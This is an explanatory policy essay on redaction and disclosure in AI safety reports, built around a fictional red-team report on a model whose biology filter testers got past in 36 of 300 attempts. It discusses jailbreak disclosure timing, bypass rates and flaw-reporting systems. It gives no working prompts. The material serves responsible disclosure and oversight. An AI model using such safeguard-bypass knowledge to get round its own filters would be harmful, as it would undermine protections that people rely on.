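New York and California treat trade secrets and dangerous biological details as equally good reasons for a cut. Readers should distinguish between them, because removing a trade secret protects the company, not the public. New York requires developers to describe and justify their cuts and to keep the full text for five years, and California has a similar rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York requires the description only "where possible". That exception makes sense because even a note such as "we removed the name of a virtual machine monitor" can be a clue.

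These rules apply to text that a developer removes, but they seem to do much less about results that were never in the document. A developer can write that a model "performed strongly" on a hacking test without giving the error rate, and it has no redaction to explain because it cut nothing. The Mythos Preview report left out numbers in this way. Carlini and colleagues explained why they had withheld the flaws, but not why they had left out the false-alarm rate.

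Officials will hear about some incidents that the public won't. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or less if lives are in danger. New York's deadline is 72 hours. California can pass the report to lawmakers, the governor or the federal government, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the public can't get it through a records request. From 2027, California will publish a yearly summary with the names removed, according to Fisher Phillips, another law firm. But the state's definition of an incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an operation like the 2025 espionage campaign might not qualify.

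Officials in California and New York may never read an unredacted system card. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version of New York's law that would have required large developers to make their full safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's emergency services, and to pay for an independent audit every year. The final version, signed in March 2026, is closer to California's law. Developers must keep the unredacted information, but neither state appears to require anyone outside the company to read it when a model comes out.

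The EU code goes further, because developers that sign it give the AI Office their full reports. The office's staff can compare these with the public summaries and ask about anything missing. A biosecurity laboratory, or a rival developer whose model has the same weakness, still sees only the summary unless the company chooses to share more.

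## Writing an AI red-team report item by item

Suppose that a company called Larkfield will publish a red-team report on its new model, Tern 2, on June 1. Larkfield, Tern 2 and all their figures are fictional. The report has three findings:

1. Tern 2 scored 58% on a private test of 200 biology questions. The company's previous model scored 44%.
2. A filter should stop Tern 2 from answering dangerous biology questions, but testers got 36 of 300 such requests past it. Larkfield needs about a month to repair the filter. Two other developers' models have the same weakness.
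3. Tern 2 found a serious vulnerability in an open-source program that volunteers maintain. They don't have a patch yet.

Larkfield can make each item in the report public, delayed or restricted. Public items appear on June 1. Delayed items appear later, on a date or after an event specified in the report. Restricted items go only to named recipients who need them. Two proposals from 2025 can help Larkfield decide what to include and what to hold back.

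### STREAM and the flaw report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test is meant to measure, how its designers built and graded it, how testers got the best performance out of the model, the results, a comparison such as human experts' scores, and the developer's conclusions. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for giving all or most of the detail.

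Some criteria cover facts that might embarrass a developer but wouldn't help an attacker. For example, the report should state what results would have changed the developer's conclusion, how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about how to interpret them.

Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. The developer can also black out the dangerous parts of an example question. STREAM scores only the reporting, so an honest account of a bad test can get full marks. It covers only benchmarks, which are tests with a fixed set of questions or tasks, so it fits Larkfield's first finding much better than the other two.

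Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped write STREAM, applied the standard to three reports that predate it, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found that none of the reports gave an example question, fully described how testers had prompted the model, or specified which results would have changed the conclusion.

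They also found that one test's format had hidden an improvement. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. On a harder version, which asks for all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and the test's designers recommended the harder one only later.

The other proposal is for anyone who finds a flaw in an AI system, including people outside the company. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a paper by 34 authors that proposes a standard flaw report. The report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy that the flaw violates. If the flaw concerns the model's answers, the report should also include how often the bad answers appear.

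A flaw report includes the method because the people who repair the flaw need it. To limit the risk, the proposal would have a coordination centre send the report to the developers and others affected, and publish it only after a delay. The centre could set the delay based on how sensitive the flaw was.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with an online form that has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and can address one report to many recipients. The form launched in July 2026 as a demonstration. At that point it delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

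### Larkfield's report

Here is how Larkfield might mark each item, assuming that attackers would need a long time to rebuild the method for getting past the filter:

| Item | Biology score | Safeguard weakness | Software vulnerability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Public: a score contains no instructions | Public: customers rely on the filter | Public: the claim doesn't name the program |
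| Model version | Public: the tested version may differ from the one on sale | Public: customers need to know if theirs is affected | Public: readers can judge who else could use the model this way |
| Safeguards on or off | Public: off, because refusals can hide ability | Public: on, because this was a test of the filter | Public: off, so ordinary customers may get less help |
| Test design | Public: format and grading affect the score | Public: the testers' skill, their time and the general technique show how hard it was | Public: readers need to know how reviewers checked the flaws |
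| Sample size | Public: 200 questions show how precise the score is | Public: 300 attempts give the successes a denominator | Public: 500 runs and 12 reported flaws show the effort and the false alarms |
| Human baseline | Public: 24 specialists averaged 39%, which gives the score a meaning | Public: five beginners failed in a day, which shows that skill matters | Public: none, because an expert search cost too much |
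| Success rate | Public: 58%, give or take 7 points, shows a real improvement | Public: 12%, with a range of 9% to 16%, shows how far to trust the filter | Public: one of the 12 flaws was real, which warns maintainers about false alarms |
| Example transcripts | Public: one question, with the pathogen and technique blacked out, shows the difficulty | Restricted: they contain wording that works | Delayed: they identify the program |
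| Method | Restricted: the questions and answers could help an attacker or end up in training data | Restricted: the exact wording may work on other models even after the repair | Delayed: it would help attackers before there is a patch |
| Remedy | Public: customers need to know that a stricter filter is on | Delayed: details of the repair would show where the gap is | Delayed: the patch would reveal the flaw |
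| Release date | Public: a review in a year stops the restriction from lasting by default | Public: July 6, so that others can hold Larkfield to it | Public: July 16, or earlier if there is a patch, so that maintainers can plan |

The delayed and restricted items are all in the rows for transcripts, method and remedy. The numbers can all be public. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists preventing misuse and keeping a test valid among the accepted reasons for withholding details, and both apply to the biology questions.

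The margin of 7 points comes from using 200 questions, since 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 200) is about 0.07. With 20 questions, the margin would be about 22 points, and Larkfield wouldn't be able to tell whether Tern 2 was better than the previous model.

Larkfield should also say what its margin measures. SecureBio, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, reported a score of 52.0% ± 0.3% on 322 virology questions over at least ten runs. That margin is so small that it probably reflects only the variation between runs. A different set of 322 questions could have moved the score by several points.

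Refusals can distort a score even more. On another of SecureBio's tests, about dangerous pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. It may have answered the easier ones, but if SecureBio had counted refusals as wrong answers, Opus 4's score would have suggested very little knowledge of the subject.

Larkfield should therefore also publish Tern 2's score with the filter on, since customers use that version. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives both kinds of result for a task about screening DNA orders. A version of the model without safeguards set a record, while the version intended for release refused the task.

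For the software finding, a count is better than a percentage. One real flaw out of 12 is about 8%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anything from under 1% to 38%.

The report should also name everyone who holds a restricted item. A government institute could hold the biology questions, and the two other developers need the wording that got past the filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods. Readers can't judge an unnamed evaluator's independence or ask it any questions.

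### If someone can rebuild the method in two days

The calculation for the door controller also works for the safeguard weakness. F is 30 days, the time the developers need to repair their filters once they have the method. H is 5 days, the time Larkfield needs to find the right people at the other two companies and agree on confidentiality. R is the time an attacker needs to work out the exact wording from a public description of the general technique.

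| What Larkfield publishes on June 1 | Days of exposure if R is 60 | Days of exposure if R is 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The general technique and the exact wording | 30 | 30 |
| Only the general technique | 0 | 33 |

If R is 60 days, Larkfield can safely describe the general technique on June 1. All three developers will have repaired their filters by July 6, more than three weeks before an attacker has a working method.

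H could well be longer than 5 days. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how Barton-Cooper reported a serious safeguard weakness to the AI company SpaceXAI in October 2025 and got only an automated reply. With R at 60, Larkfield could spend up to 30 days reaching the other developers before their users were exposed.

If R is only 2 days, describing the technique without the wording is slightly worse than publishing everything. Instead of publishing the wording too, Larkfield could delay the general technique until July 6 and, until then, publish only the success rate and the kind of request that got through.

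Larkfield can test both drafts before it publishes by giving the longer one to testers who have never seen the method and the shorter one to a second group, with AI agents to help both. Suppose the first group succeeds in 2 days and the second is still stuck after 10. If attackers are no better than these testers, R for the shorter draft is more than 10 days. Publishing that draft would avoid at least 5 days of exposure compared with publishing everything, and perhaps all 30.

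Larkfield could also say nothing about the weakness until July 6. This would give attackers even less to work with, but customers would spend five weeks trusting a filter that fails about one time in eight against skilled testers. Publishing the failure rate is probably better for most kinds of misuse. If the filter is the main obstacle to getting help with a pandemic virus, Larkfield should say nothing publicly, tell the authorities, and take Tern 2 offline until the repair is ready. That still wouldn't protect the other two developers' models.

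### Common failures

Readers can often spot a badly made cut without knowing what is missing:

| Failure | Sign in the report | How to prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A redaction hides weak evidence | The main conclusion depends on the missing part | An outsider reads the full text and says whether the cuts affect the conclusions |
| The authors' earlier papers give away the missing detail | The reference list includes their own work on a similar technique | Testers try to fill the gap from those papers |
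| A result has no denominator | The report says "some" or "rarely", or gives only the number of successes | State the number of attempts |
| Other developers have the same flaw but nobody told them | The report calls the flaw common but doesn't mention private warnings | List the companies warned and the dates, or have an outsider confirm them |
| A promised release never comes | More detail will follow "in the coming months" | Set a date and let an outside holder publish if the company doesn't |

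Recognising weak evidence often takes an outsider with extra access. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, using some non-public material, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was a survey about the model's use, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and other problems. If a company blacked out the details of such a survey, readers might assume that the evidence was strong but secret.

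SecureBio follows a standard it developed with other evaluators to prevent this. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but not to hide unfavourable results, and SecureBio says whether any cuts materially affect its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* includes a similar statement covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) also read Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and reviewed the redactions in the public version.

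An earlier paper can undo a redaction, as with Google's quantum circuits, whose key idea Gidney's team had already published. If Larkfield's researchers described a similar technique at a conference last year, the testers who estimate R should get that paper too. Otherwise their estimate will be too long.

A missing denominator is the easiest failure to fix. Larkfield only has to say that 36 of 300 requests got past the filter.

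Developers may not tell each other about shared flaws unless someone makes them. In their survey of 12 reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. The person who finds the flaw therefore has to send a separate report to every company, on forms with 7 to 53 fields. Only two forms asked whether the reporter had gone public or was about to, so Larkfield should include its June 1 date in its private warnings even if nobody asks for it.

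Contracts can also restrict disclosure. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic require outside researchers in their main reward programmes for biological and chemical weaknesses to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even weaknesses the company has fixed, unless it permits disclosure. It is unclear whether a researcher who has signed may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity weaknesses explicitly allows such warnings and doesn't require a confidentiality agreement.

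Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping harmful answers and full prompts confidential, but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or an agreed waiting period. They also want an exception for warning governments and other affected developers. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has reported such weaknesses and Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers. Still, their suggestion would keep the dangerous details secret and let other developers repair the same weakness.

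To make a promised release harder to forget, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends publishing a timeline of when each audience received the results. It also asks whether the developer ran any tests that it didn't report. A timeline alone can't force a release, as Anthropic's overdue software flaws show. Larkfield could give the delayed text to the government institute on June 1, with permission to publish it on July 6 if Larkfield has neither published it nor given a public reason.

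### The objection that a score is an advertisement

Someone who wants help with a biological weapon may learn from a public score which model to try. This is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, and Larkfield makes it worse by reporting in the same document that skilled testers can get past the filter.

Publishing a general biology score probably adds little risk because similar scores are already public. SecureBio reported in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had outscored every human expert on all four of its knowledge tests. Attackers can also try several models themselves, while a health official is unlikely to have the time or the questions to test them properly. Keeping the score secret would leave the official worse informed without hiding much from attackers.

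Evaluators also publish safeguard scores, although these are more useful to attackers. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. An attacker can infer that the model may be easier to misuse, but customers and regulators also get a reason to demand a better filter, which they wouldn't have if only OpenAI knew the score.

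This reply is weaker if Tern 2 is the first model with a particular dangerous ability, or if the score is very specific. A table of results for each laboratory technique could show an attacker where the model would help most. Larkfield should publish the overall score and give the breakdown only to the government institute. If Tern 2 is the first model with the dangerous ability, Larkfield should restrict access to it before publishing the score.
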